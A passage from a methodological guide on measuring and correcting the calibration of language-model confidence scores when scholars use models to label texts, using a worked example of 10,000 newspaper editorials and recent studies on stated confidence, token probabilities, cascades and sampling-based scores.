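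The context also changed how well token probability ranked the answers. The average AUROC of token probability was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence, which the researchers held fixed, had an average AUROC of 0.702, so on average it ranked the answers better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instructions, and asking for a short answer was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence.

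This sensitivity may help explain why studies disagree. In the medical study by Bentegeac and colleagues, token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the reverse for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on four text-classification datasets, with an AUROC of 0.623 for the label's token probability and 0.661 for stated confidence.

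They also tested a combination of the two. The model states a confidence from 0 to 100, and the program replaces each digit with the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.7 and 8 with 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with 0.8 and 0 with 0.2, the score is 87 + 4, or 91. This raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.670, but it distinguished between many more cases. On one set, the weighted score took 630 different values, compared with eight for stated confidence.

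Context matters less when a model chooses from a closed list of answers. When Kim and Kang gave the models lettered options, changing the context altered the difference in AUROC between the two kinds of score by only 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 for free answers, and never changed which kind had the higher AUROC. Calibration was less stable, and for one of the five models it still depended heavily on the context. Kim and Kang didn't test proprietary models or models that reason before answering, so the size of these effects in the products most scholars use is unknown.

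The prompt is therefore part of the measurement. If the scholar tests the score on the 500 hand-coded editorials and then rewords the instructions for the other 9,500, the test no longer applies. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another. The scholar should settle the wording before testing, use it for every editorial and report it in full.

### Checking a trial batch

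Most faults in the extraction leave a visible pattern, so a trial run of about 50 editorials is worthwhile before the full collection. A few checks require sending the same editorials again.

| Pattern in the data | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list of log probabilities | The output format, or a missing setting | Request plain text and check the settings |
| Much of the probability outside the labels | The wrong token, or a prompt that invites other replies | Read the full replies, then correct the position or the prompt |
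| A permitted label missing from the alternatives | The limit on how many the service returns | Use an upper bound for its probability |
| Scores near 1, but labels that change between runs | Reasoning before the label | Ask for the label first |
| Scores that vary for identical requests | Variation in the service | Repeat a sample and measure the variation |
| Scores that change when the options change places | A preference for one position | Average over both orders |

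Log probabilities can come back empty because of *structured output*, a setting that forces the reply into a fixed data format. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned nine log probabilities for a plain reply and none when the same request specified a format. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. This is one user's undated report, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. A one-word label doesn't need a data format, because the scholar's own program can put it into a table.

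The limit on alternatives has little effect on this kind of task, because the permitted labels are nearly always among the most probable tokens if the prompt asks for them clearly. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* found that shortening the list changed the calibration error by at most 0.00006 on four-option questions. Gulati and Wunder found that a limit of 20 changed the AUROC of a yes-or-no score by less than 0.0001.

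A label can still be missing from the returned alternatives when the model gives another label nearly all the probability, or when the list of labels is long. The missing label's probability can't be higher than that of the last alternative returned, or than what is left after adding up all the returned probabilities. If the 20 alternatives add up to 0.998, leaving 0.002, and the last has a probability of 0.00005, the missing token has a probability of at most 0.00005. Treating it as zero is harmless when the confidence score is the top probability, but a margin between log probabilities has to be calculated with the upper bound, because zero has no logarithm.

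A service that returns only the chosen token and its probability is more limiting. In the worked example, the scholar would see 0.62 for "Yes" and could not tell how much of the remaining 0.38 belonged to " yes". If the service also returned one alternative, "No" at 0.20, renormalising would give 0.62/0.82, or 0.756, which is very close to the full result.

The limit matters more for long free text. Sneiderman found that the 20 most probable tokens left out more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. *HALT* (2026) reports that the top 20 contained between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. Entropy calculated over whole paragraphs is therefore likely to be somewhat inaccurate.

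Identical requests don't always get identical results, even when the model always picks its most probable token. Gulati and Wunder could reproduce only about 47% of outputs exactly on their own hardware. Those outputs included long mathematical solutions, in which one changed token can alter everything after it, so one-word labels should vary much less. Sending the trial batch twice will show whether the variation matters. Some labels can be expected to change when their scores are close to 0.5, but if labels change at 0.99, either something is wrong with the extraction or the model is reasoning before it answers.

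Models can also favour an option because of its position, as GPT-3.5 did when it gave option A a probability of 91% whichever filing date was listed there. The scholar can test for this by listing "No" before "Yes" in a second run. If an editorial scores 0.85 for "Yes" in one order and 0.60 in the other, the average of 0.725 removes much of the effect of position, and the difference of 0.25 is a reason to reread the editorial. Running both orders doubles the cost, so if the trial batch shows little difference, one order is enough for the full collection.

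## Checking and correcting calibration on your own material

Once every label has a score, the scholar can have people code some of the texts to check how often labels with a given score are right in this collection. A few hundred hand-coded cases will show roughly how overconfident the model is, and are usually enough to correct much of the error in its scores. The correction holds only for texts like those in the sample, and it does little or nothing to separate right labels from wrong ones.

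### Drawing and coding the sample

This section and later ones use the 10,000 newspaper editorials as an example, with invented figures. The model has labelled each editorial "Yes" or "No", with a renormalised probability as the score. The scholar draws 500 editorials at random and has people code them.

The scholar has to draw the sample from the whole collection, because the model may be more accurate on editorials that are easy to find or read than on the rest. Reprints are also a problem, because six copies of one editorial are not six independent tests. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with repeated answers to one question in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, a study of how to repair and audit confidence scores, and they count questions rather than answers. For the editorials, removing duplicates before drawing the sample is enough.

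The coders should see the text but not the model's label or score. Someone who knows that the model answered "Yes" may read an ambivalent editorial as supportive, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Ideally, two people code each editorial separately and settle their disagreements before anyone compares the results with the model's labels. They should record these disagreements, because a model error on a text that divided the coders should be interpreted differently from an error on one they agreed on.

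### Comparing scores with accuracy

The scholar then sorts the 500 cases into groups by score and counts the right labels in each.

| Mean score | Editorials | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 28 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| 0.80 | 75 | 48 | 64% | 53% to 74% |
| 0.96 | 125 | 100 | 80% | 72% to 86% |
| 0.998 | 250 | 235 | 94% | 90% to 96% |

In total, 411 of the 500 labels are right, an accuracy of 82.2%. The mean confidence is

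$$\frac{50(0.60)+75(0.80)+125(0.96)+250(0.998)}{500} = \frac{459.5}{500} = 0.919$$

The model is therefore overconfident by nearly ten percentage points. The ECE is

$$0.10(0.04)+0.15(0.16)+0.25(0.16)+0.50(0.058) = 0.097$$

The intervals show how far chance could have moved each result. They use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" for small groups and for accuracies near 100%. For an observed accuracy $\hat{p}$ in a group of $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, it is

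$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

In the smallest group, 28 of the 50 labels were right, which gives an interval for the true accuracy of 42% to 69%. The mean score of 0.60 lies inside it, so there is no evidence of overconfidence in this group. But the true accuracy could also be 45%, in which case the labels would be wrong more often than right. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases. The full collection should contain about 1,000 editorials with scores like these, so the scholar could draw another 150 from that group alone, as long as she gives the group's editorials less weight when she calculates overall accuracy.

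In the other three groups, the mean score is above the whole interval, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking is still useful, because accuracy rises from 56% to 94% across the groups, and the AUROC is about 0.75 if every case has its group's mean score.

### Three ways to correct the scores

All three common corrections learn from the hand-coded cases how to turn a raw score into a better estimate of accuracy. *Temperature scaling* is the simplest. For a score $c$ on a question with two labels, it divides the log odds $x$ by one number, $T$:

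$$x = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/T}}$$

The scholar's program finds the $T$ that gives the lowest average loss on the hand-coded cases, where the loss is $-\ln\hat{c}$ for a right label and $-\ln(1-\hat{c})$ for a wrong one. Computed from the group means instead of the individual scores, the best $T$ for the editorials is about 2.27. Scores of 0.60, 0.80, 0.96 and 0.998 become 0.54, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.94, very close to the accuracy in each group. With three or more labels, the program divides the log probability of every label by $T$ and renormalises.

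Temperature scaling adjusts all scores by one factor, which may not suit both high and low scores. It also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and can't bring a higher score below 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a test of stated confidence. Gemma3-1B, a small open-weight model, stated high confidence but was usually wrong on a set of science questions, with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 0.262.

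*Platt scaling* lowered it to 0.030, because it adds a second number that can shift every score up or down:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

If $b$ is 0, Platt scaling is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$. For the editorials, the best values are about 0.44 for $a$ and almost 0 for $b$, so the two methods give nearly the same results. Platt scaling assumes that accuracy follows this S-shaped curve as a function of the log odds.

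*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a particular curve, only that a higher score never means lower accuracy. It looks for the non-decreasing function $g$ that comes closest to the outcomes $y_i$, which are 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-g(c_i)\bigr)^2$$

Isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores where accuracy falls as the score rises. Accuracy already rises across the four groups of editorials, so their corrected scores would equal their accuracies of 0.56, 0.64, 0.80 and 0.94. If only 40 of the 75 labels in the second group had been right, its accuracy would have been 53%, lower than the first group's. Both groups would then have received the same score of 0.54, because 68 of their 125 labels would have been right.

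None of these methods can recover detail that rounding has removed. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested "typed decision models", which choose from options supplied by the user and return a probability for each. One model, Jev, rounds to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers had a probability of exactly 1.00. A probability of 1 has infinite log odds, so temperature scaling cannot change it.

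### How many gold labels a correction needs

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on five open-weight models and three sets of mathematical problems. About 50 cases with known answers were enough to improve calibration substantially. For the average probability of the answer tokens, the best temperatures ranged from 1.67 to 4.48, so there is no standard value to use. Isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest set, the ECE fell from 0.622 to 0.091 with temperature scaling and to 0.064 with isotonic regression.

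*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with 100 labelled cases and a different kind of score, which comes from a separate model that predicts whether an answer is right. On four language models new to that predictor, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from between 0.21 and 0.30 to about 0.07 or 0.08, and isotonic regression reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.06.

The number of errors in the sample matters as much as its size. Ma and colleagues found that harder problem sets needed fewer labelled cases, because a small sample of easy problems may contain almost no confident mistakes. In the editorials example, a sample of 50 would contain about nine errors, probably only one or two of them in the top group, while the full 500 contain 89. Isotonic regression did well in both studies but can fit chance patterns in a small sample, so a reasonable plan is to use temperature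 or Platt scaling with 100 or 200 gold labels, and to try isotonic regression as well with 500.

Borrowing a correction instead of fitting one to your own material can make the scores worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used a fixed coefficient from earlier work to move a model's forecasts further from 0.5, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

### Testing the correction on new cases

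With $T = 2.27$, the ECE of the 500 editorials falls from 0.097 to about 0.004. This figure is too good, because the same cases supplied the correction and the test. Even a perfectly calibrated score would show some gaps by chance. For a group of $n$ cases with true accuracy $p$, the average size of the gap is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Across the four groups, that gives an expected ECE of about 0.025. An ECE of 0.004 on the fitting cases is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the other 9,500 editorials.

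*Cross-validation* gives a fairer test. The scholar divides the 500 cases at random into five sets of 100, fits the correction on four sets and applies it to the fifth. She repeats this with each set in turn, so that every case gets a corrected score from a fit that did not include it. She reports the ECE and Brier score calculated from these corrected scores, and can then fit the final correction on all 500 cases. If she has reworded the prompt several times to improve results on the same 500 editorials, even the cross-validated results will be too favourable, and she needs some fresh cases.

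The formula also shows why ECEs are hard to compare across projects. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.057 with 100 cases in the same four groups, or with 500 cases in 20 groups. Using fewer groups reduces this effect but can hide real errors. The scholar should choose the groups before seeing the results, and report their sizes and the Brier score alongside the ECE.

### Why a correction leaves the ranking alone

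Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive $a$) preserve the order of the scores, so they don't change the AUROC, which depends only on that order. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair either, but it can create ties. These can raise the AUROC if the original order was partly wrong, because a tied pair counts half and a wrongly ordered pair counts nothing. In the comparison by Hayes and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 and left the AUROC at 0.610. Isotonic regression raised the AUROC to 0.644, but the ranking was still weak.

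Researchers sometimes fit a separate correction for each part of the data, which can slightly change how items rank by confidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) did this by subject, and AUROC changed by at most 0.003.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) shows that a confidence score can be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The score came from the average token entropy of an open-weight model's answers to 790 questions about common misconceptions. Platt scaling with five-fold cross-validation cut the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, but the AUROC was only 0.599. The Brier score fell from 0.285 to 0.247. Giving every answer a score of 0.546, the proportion that were right, would have done almost as well, with a Brier score of 0.248. Another language model graded the answers, and its mistakes may have lowered the AUROC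 somewhat.

Dey and colleagues explain the limit by dividing the expected squared error of a corrected score into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{noise} + \text{differences hidden by the score} + \text{error in the correction}$$

Noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict from the available information. Refitting can reduce only the part that comes from miscalibration. In one example, a model gives every answer a score of 0.9, but only 80% of the answers are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Lowering the score to 0.8 reduces the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 and makes the ECE zero. Anyone who could identify the time conversions could predict every wrong answer, but the score is still the same for right and wrong answers.

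### Finding badly calibrated subgroups

The same thing can happen with the editorials. Suppose the top group of 250 includes 40 from regional newspapers and 210 from national ones, and the model labelled 28 of the regional and 207 of the national editorials correctly. The corrected score is 0.94 for every editorial in the group, which matches the group's overall accuracy, but accuracy is 70% for the regional papers, with an interval from 55% to 82%, and nearly 99% for the national ones.

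Brom found a similar pattern in an open-weight decision model that sorted requests in Portuguese by purpose. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times. Brom notes that small groups have a higher ECE by chance, but that explains only part of the difference. In Liu's study, the ranking itself depended on the subject. In one experiment, answers with higher entropy were more often wrong in 12 of the 24 question categories and more often right in the other 12.

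The scholar should therefore repeat the comparison for subgroups that matter to the research question, such as type of newspaper, decade or length of text, ideally listing them before looking at the results. If she checks 20 subgroups at the 95% level, she can expect about one to look miscalibrated by chance. Dey and colleagues propose a test for errors that vary with measured features of the texts, but they warn that finding none does not prove the remaining errors are small.

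If a subgroup is large enough, the scholar can fit a separate correction for it. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that a single Platt correction worked well on two programming tasks, with a best ECE below 0.08. On a third task, where the errors seemed more varied, ECE usually stayed above 0.14. Local corrections then helped many of the models.

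Correcting each group separately can also improve the ranking, because it adds information that the score lacks. If the 40 regional editorials in the top group receive a score of 0.70 and the 210 national ones receive 0.986, the AUROC on the 500 cases rises from 0.75 to 0.79. The scholar knows which newspaper each editorial came from, so she can apply this correction to the whole collection. She can't do the same for irony unless a person or another model first identifies the ironic editorials.

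A better calibrated score does not automatically improve decisions about which cases to review. In one test by Dey and colleagues, a small change in the correction lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. Every score then fell below the cut-off of 0.9, and the share of answers accepted without review dropped from 73% to zero. After any correction, the scholar has to choose the cut-off for review again.

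### New material and new model versions

Ma and colleagues also took corrections fitted on one model or problem set and applied them unchanged to another. The table shows four of their results for the average probability of the answer tokens. A positive number means the ECE was worse with the correction than without it.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
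| Llama, easier problems | Llama, harder problems | -0.083 | -0.209 |
| Llama, harder problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.213 | +0.189 |
| Llama, easier problems | Qwen, easier problems | -0.002 | -0.003 |
| Qwen, easier problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.658 | +0.458 |

The correction fitted on harder problems failed on easier ones because a correction that suits frequent errors lowers scores too much when errors are rare. A scholar who fits a correction on a confusing parliamentary debate could have the same problem when applying it to a later, simpler debate.

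Small differences in the texts can also matter. Brom set a cut-off on English requests so that at least 95% of the answers Jev gave above it would be right, then applied it in 51 other language settings. The target held in only eight, although Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all 51. In another test, typing errors and missing punctuation lowered Jev's accuracy in English from 96.1% to 94.8%, which broke the 95% target in 75% of the trials. Old newspapers often contain scanning errors, so a correction fitted on clean modern text may not suit them.

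The evidence on model updates is less direct, because Ma and colleagues compared different families of open-weight models, not two versions of a proprietary one. But Plaut and colleagues found that calibration differed greatly between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, so it is safest to assume that a correction no longer holds once the model version changes.

Testing a new version of the model takes little work, because the gold labels remain valid. The scholar sends the same 500 editorials to the new version and refits the correction. New material takes more work, because someone has to code a fresh sample.

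| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model, its version or the reasoning setting | Rerun the 500 coded editorials and refit |
| The prompt or the permitted labels | Rerun them and refit; recode them if the labels mean something different |
| The topic, period, language or type of newspaper | Draw and code a new sample of at least 100 |
| The quality of the text, such as worse scans | Draw and code a new sample of at least 100 |
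| Nothing announced, but the labelling takes weeks | Resend about 50 editorials at the start and end, and compare the scores |

A new sample of 100 can reveal a large change but not a small one. If the corrected scores average 0.82 and only 70 of the 100 new labels are right, the interval for accuracy runs from 60% to 78%, so the old correction no longer fits. If 78 are right, the sample is too small to show whether the correction still fits, and the scholar should code more cases before relying on the scores.

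Dey and colleagues offer a way to adapt a correction to unlabelled material. They train a second model on old labelled cases to predict which answers are right, then use its predictions on the new material in place of gold labels. When the difficulty, task or subject changed, this reduced the squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with keeping the old isotonic correction. The method can fail if the second model consistently errs in the same direction, so they still use some gold labels from the new material to decide whether to adopt the adapted correction.

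## Estimating confidence when the probabilities are withheld

If a provider returns no token probabilities, the scholar can ask the model how sure it is, run it several times, compare it with other models or use probabilities from an open-weight model. Most of these methods give every label a score, which she can check and correct against hand-coded cases. None reliably detects an error that the model makes consistently.

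### Stated confidence

The cheapest substitute is to add a line to the prompt, such as "After your answer, give the probability from 0 to 100 that it is correct." This needs no additional calls and only a few more tokens. The model writes the number as text, so it need not match the probability of the label. Only testing can show whether the number is useful, and results have improved since the medical study by Bentegeac and colleagues, in which stated confidence hardly varied.

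*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for text labelling. It compares 19 language models with Jev, TypeSafe's decision model, on 7,977 items from 18 public labelling tasks, including stance in tweets, politeness in requests and ideology in books. The language models labelled the items and stated a confidence for each label, while Jev returned a probability for every permitted label instead of writing text.

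None of the 19 language models came with usable token probabilities. The researchers accessed all of the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies, so the result doesn't show that every provider's own service withholds the probabilities. The OpenAI, Gemini and GLM models ran with reasoning effort set to "low", Kimi ran with reasoning off, and the others ran at a temperature of zero. Other settings might give different scores.

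Three of the tasks served as a pilot. The table gives medians over the other 15 for Jev and six of the language models.

| Model | ECE | ECE with equal-sized groups | ECE after temperature scaling | Labels scored 0.9 or higher | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.090 | 10% | 94% |
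| Jev | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.121 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.083 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.127 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.133 | 86% | 64% |

The three Claude models had a lower calibration error than Jev, although Jev was trained to give calibrated probabilities. The other 16 language models had a higher error than Jev. The difference between Opus 5 and Jev is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for their medians overlap (0.046 to 0.137 for Opus 5, 0.108 to 0.233 for Jev). Part of the Claude models' advantage comes from the way expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence. Models tend to give their confidence as one of a few round numbers, so when each group covers an equal range of confidence, most answers fall into a few groups, where overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. When each group holds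 the same number of answers, Sonnet 5's error doubles and is about the same as Jev's.

A scholar can't assume that a model's stated confidence is reliable. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 86% of its labels a score of 0.9 or higher, and about a third of those labels were wrong. Temperature scaling, fitted on the three pilot tasks, reduced its ECE to 0.133. The fitted temperature was about 6, which turns a stated 0.95 into 0.62. The same procedure improved calibration for most of the badly calibrated models but made it slightly worse for Opus 5.

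When asked for a confidence score, DeepSeek V3.2 returned a negative number on 55% of the items. Asking for a score can also change the labels a model gives. On the pilot tasks, the median change in accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points, but the largest was 11.4.

Low stated confidence also does not reliably identify texts that people find hard. For the politeness task, five people had rated each request. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the spread of these ratings with the confidence of six models, and the correlation was never above 0.14. The few statistically significant correlations were positive, so those models were slightly more confident where the raters disagreed more.

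### High confidence at near-chance accuracy

The worst result came from a task on empathy in online peer support. The models had to judge whether a reply explored the feelings of the person seeking help strongly, weakly or not at all. Each category had 166 of the 498 items, so random guessing would get a third of them right. Jev got 37% right. It gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those labels were correct. Its ECE was 0.538.

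Jev put 422 of the 498 replies in the "not at all" category. It recognised four of the 166 replies whose gold label was strong exploration. The three Claude models with the best stated confidence overall did no better here. Their accuracies were 37% to 39%, and each had an ECE above 0.5.

An older and much smaller model, RoBERTa-large, did far better on the task after training on labelled examples, with a *macro-F1* score of 71.6 compared with 26.9 for Jev. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false ones in each category and averages over the categories. A likely explanation is that the prompt didn't convey what the coders meant by exploration, so the models confidently answered a slightly different question. A scholar who asks a model whether an editorial "supports" a bill could have the same problem if her coders count conditional support and the model doesn't.

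Results on the other tasks did not predict this failure. Ibrahim and Zaki had expected trouble on a different task, identifying features of Indian English dialect in a text, but Jev's ECE there was only 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in their main comparison. They conclude that scholars need a small hand-coded sample for every concept they measure.

### Decision models and cascades

A decision model replaces the language model's labels as well as its missing probabilities. Labelling all 7,977 items with the decision model Jev cost $0.21, compared with $48.50 for Opus 5, but Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1.

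The evidence on Jev's confidence is mixed. Brom found that it separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96 across the two decision models in the study. Of the earlier evaluations that Brom reviews, one found Jev well calibrated on 37 datasets and another found it systematically underconfident. Users also have to know which number they are reading. Jev's "confidence" is not the probability $p$ of the chosen label but a rescaled version that depends on the number of options $k$:

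$$\text{confidence} = \frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

With two labels, a probability of 0.95 becomes a confidence of 0.90, and a probability of 0.50 becomes a confidence of 0. The probability is the natural choice for measuring calibration. Ibrahim and Zaki used the confidence figure for their main results, but the median ECE was similar (0.168) with the probability.

They also tested Jev as the first stage of a *cascade*. Jev labels every item. The program keeps the labels above a confidence threshold and sends the other items to a language model, called the partner.

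| Partner | Threshold | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy of the partner alone | Cost compared with the partner alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8 | 67.4% | 67.8% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5 | 63.9% | 62.2% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 63.8% | 62.6% | 84% |

The researchers say the cascade matches the partner at a quarter to half of its cost, which is true for Haiku and roughly true for Gemini. It isn't true for Gemma, which is already so cheap that at a threshold of 0.8 the cascade cost more than Gemma alone. They tried six thresholds for each partner, so a new project that chooses its threshold in advance may do a little worse. The cascades with Haiku and Gemma were more accurate than either partner alone because Jev and the language models made different mistakes.

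A cascade may save little money for a scholar with 10,000 editorials. It also provides probabilities only for the labels from Jev, so she would still need another score for the harder editorials that went to the partner.

### Agreement among repeated runs

A scholar can also send the same editorial several times at a temperature of 1 and score each label by the share of replies that give it. If eight of ten replies are "Yes", that label scores 0.8. Repeated runs are most valuable for reasoning models, because they cover many lines of reasoning instead of one and because the services that offer these models are the least likely to return probabilities.

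Running each of 10,000 editorials ten times takes 100,000 calls and still gives only a rough score for each one. If the true share is 0.8, the observed share will often be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Chat models' probabilities also tend to bunch near 1, where ten runs rarely distinguish one probability from another. A label with a probability of 0.99 appears in all ten runs about 90% of the time, and one with 0.9999 almost always does. At 0.99, the scholar would need about 69 runs for an even chance of seeing at least one different answer. She can reduce the number of calls by running every editorial three times and adding runs only where the answers differ, although this misses some doubtful cases.

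Using few runs also makes calibration look worse than it is. With one run, every score is 0 or 1, so the model appears completely certain even when its probability is 0.6. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, measured this effect with open-weight models whose true probabilities they could read. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the calibration error was 0.114. Estimates of this error were typically off by 0.305 with one run, 0.082 with four and 0.044 with eight.

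Rewording the question between runs shows how far an answer depends on the wording, which repeating an identical request can't do. In Scher's legal cases, rewording exposed answers that flipped from a firm yes to a firm no. A score based on reworded questions no longer estimates the label's probability under any one prompt, but it may be a better guide to whether the label is trustworthy. Neither method helps when the model misreads irony the same way every time.

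### Grouping free answers by meaning

Counting identical replies doesn't work for open questions, because the model can word one answer in many ways. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with *semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. When the service returns no probabilities, the method uses each group's share of the answers as its probability.

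Suppose the scholar asks ten times for an editorial's main objection to the bill. Six answers name the bill's cost, three name the powers it takes from local government, and one names its timing. The semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten answers were worded differently and she counted each as a separate answer, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30, even though most of them agree.

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected wrong answers better than entropy calculated over the wordings. Semantic entropy is meant to catch errors that vary from run to run, so, like simple agreement, it misses a mistake that the model repeats. A model may also wrongly group "too expensive for taxpayers" with "too expensive for employers". The scholar might be studying that distinction, so she should read some of the groups herself.

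Entropy can rank answers by how uncertain the model is, but it isn't the probability that an answer is right. The share of sampled answers in the largest group, 0.6 here, is easier to calibrate. When the answers come from a fixed list of labels, they don't need grouping, and semantic entropy is just the entropy of the label shares.

### Disagreement among different models

Two models from different developers may make different mistakes, so labels on which they disagree are more suspect. Checking for disagreement requires one call per model for each editorial, and it works well only if the models' errors are fairly independent. If there are two possible labels and each model is right on 90% of the editorials, models with independent errors will agree on 82% of the editorials and be right on about 99% of those. If the models make exactly the same errors, they will never disagree, and the labels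 they agree on will still be right only 90% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Error rate where they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

In the second case, a scholar who trusted every agreed label would accept five times as many errors per label as in the first. Ibrahim and Zaki's results include both cases. On the dialect task, only Jev was right on 106 of the 266 items and only the best language model was right on 40, so exactly one of the two was right on more than half the items. On the empathy task, Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash both put most replies in the same category, and their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

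Disagreement can also mean that the text is ambiguous. It is a coarse score because two models can only agree or disagree, and a third model adds few levels. The scholar can still estimate a probability for each level by counting how often its labels are right in the hand-coded sample. Choosing models from different developers makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, because developers train on much of the same text.

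### An open-weight model as a proxy

The scholar can use an open-weight model as a *proxy* by keeping the proprietary model's labels and scoring them with the open-weight model. If the proprietary model labels an editorial "Yes", she gives the open-weight model the same text and question and reads its probability for "Yes". This gives her an unrounded score for every label. Each editorial takes one call to each model, or one call and some computing time if she runs the open-weight model herself.

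The score measures how plausible the proprietary model's answer is according to a second model, the proxy. It is useful when the same texts are difficult for both models. A weaker proxy may give a correct answer a low score because it misinterprets an editorial, and may give a wrong answer a high score when both models miss the irony. The gains from the cascades came from combining models that made different mistakes. This is a reason for caution, because a proxy that has difficulty with different texts is less useful for detecting the proprietary model's errors.

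The scholar can test the proxy directly on the hand-coded sample by calculating the AUROC of its scores against the proprietary model's right and wrong labels, not the proxy's own. If the AUROC is near 0.5, she should discard the proxy. If the proxy's scores and stated confidence are both informative, she can fit one correction that uses both and check whether it ranks new cases better than either alone.

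### One comparison per item

Plaud and colleagues developed a way to measure the calibration of a set of answers from one yes-or-no comparison per item. Their method uses *logit bias*, a setting in some services that lets the user add a number to a token's logit before the model picks a token. If there are two one-token labels and the model always picks the more probable one, the user can tell from the reply whether the hidden probability is above a threshold they choose.

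To test whether the probability of "Yes" is at least 0.8, the scholar subtracts the log odds of 0.8, which is 1.39, from the logit for "Yes". If the hidden probability is 0.90, the logit for "Yes" starts 2.20 higher than the logit for "No". It is 0.81 higher after the subtraction, so the model answers "Yes". If the hidden probability is 0.75, the logit for "Yes" starts only 1.10 higher. It is 0.29 lower after the subtraction, so the model answers "No".

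One comparison says little about one editorial, but the comparisons add up. Suppose the scholar tests 100 randomly chosen coded editorials at 0.8 and another 100 at 0.9. At 0.8, 40 pass, and the coders judged 28 of those to support the bill. At 0.9, 30 pass, and 23 of those support it. Since both groups are random samples, about 10% of the collection has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 5% of the collection lies in that range and supports the bill. The contribution of this range to the calibration error uses its midpoint, 0.85:

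$$(0.28-0.23) - 0.85\,(0.40-0.30) = -0.035$$

The negative sign means the model is overconfident in this range. Repeating this for the other ranges and adding the absolute values gives the calibration error of the whole set without revealing the probability of any editorial.

Subtracting one sample from another adds a lot of noise. In the example, the 10% could easily be 0% or 20%. Under Plaud and colleagues' theoretical bounds, halving the typical error takes about 32 times as many coded cases, compared with eight times when the probabilities are visible. With 500 coded editorials, the scholar should use only three or four ranges.

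The method did well in tests on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sets of 3,270 and 56,168 questions. Its estimate of the calibration error was typically off by 0.001 to 0.057. Among the methods that need one call per item, it came closest in six of eight comparisons. Stated confidence was often much further off, for example by 0.208 for Llama on the smaller set. The comparison measures how well each method reproduces the calibration of the token probabilities, so it doesn't show that the stated confidence was itself badly calibrated.

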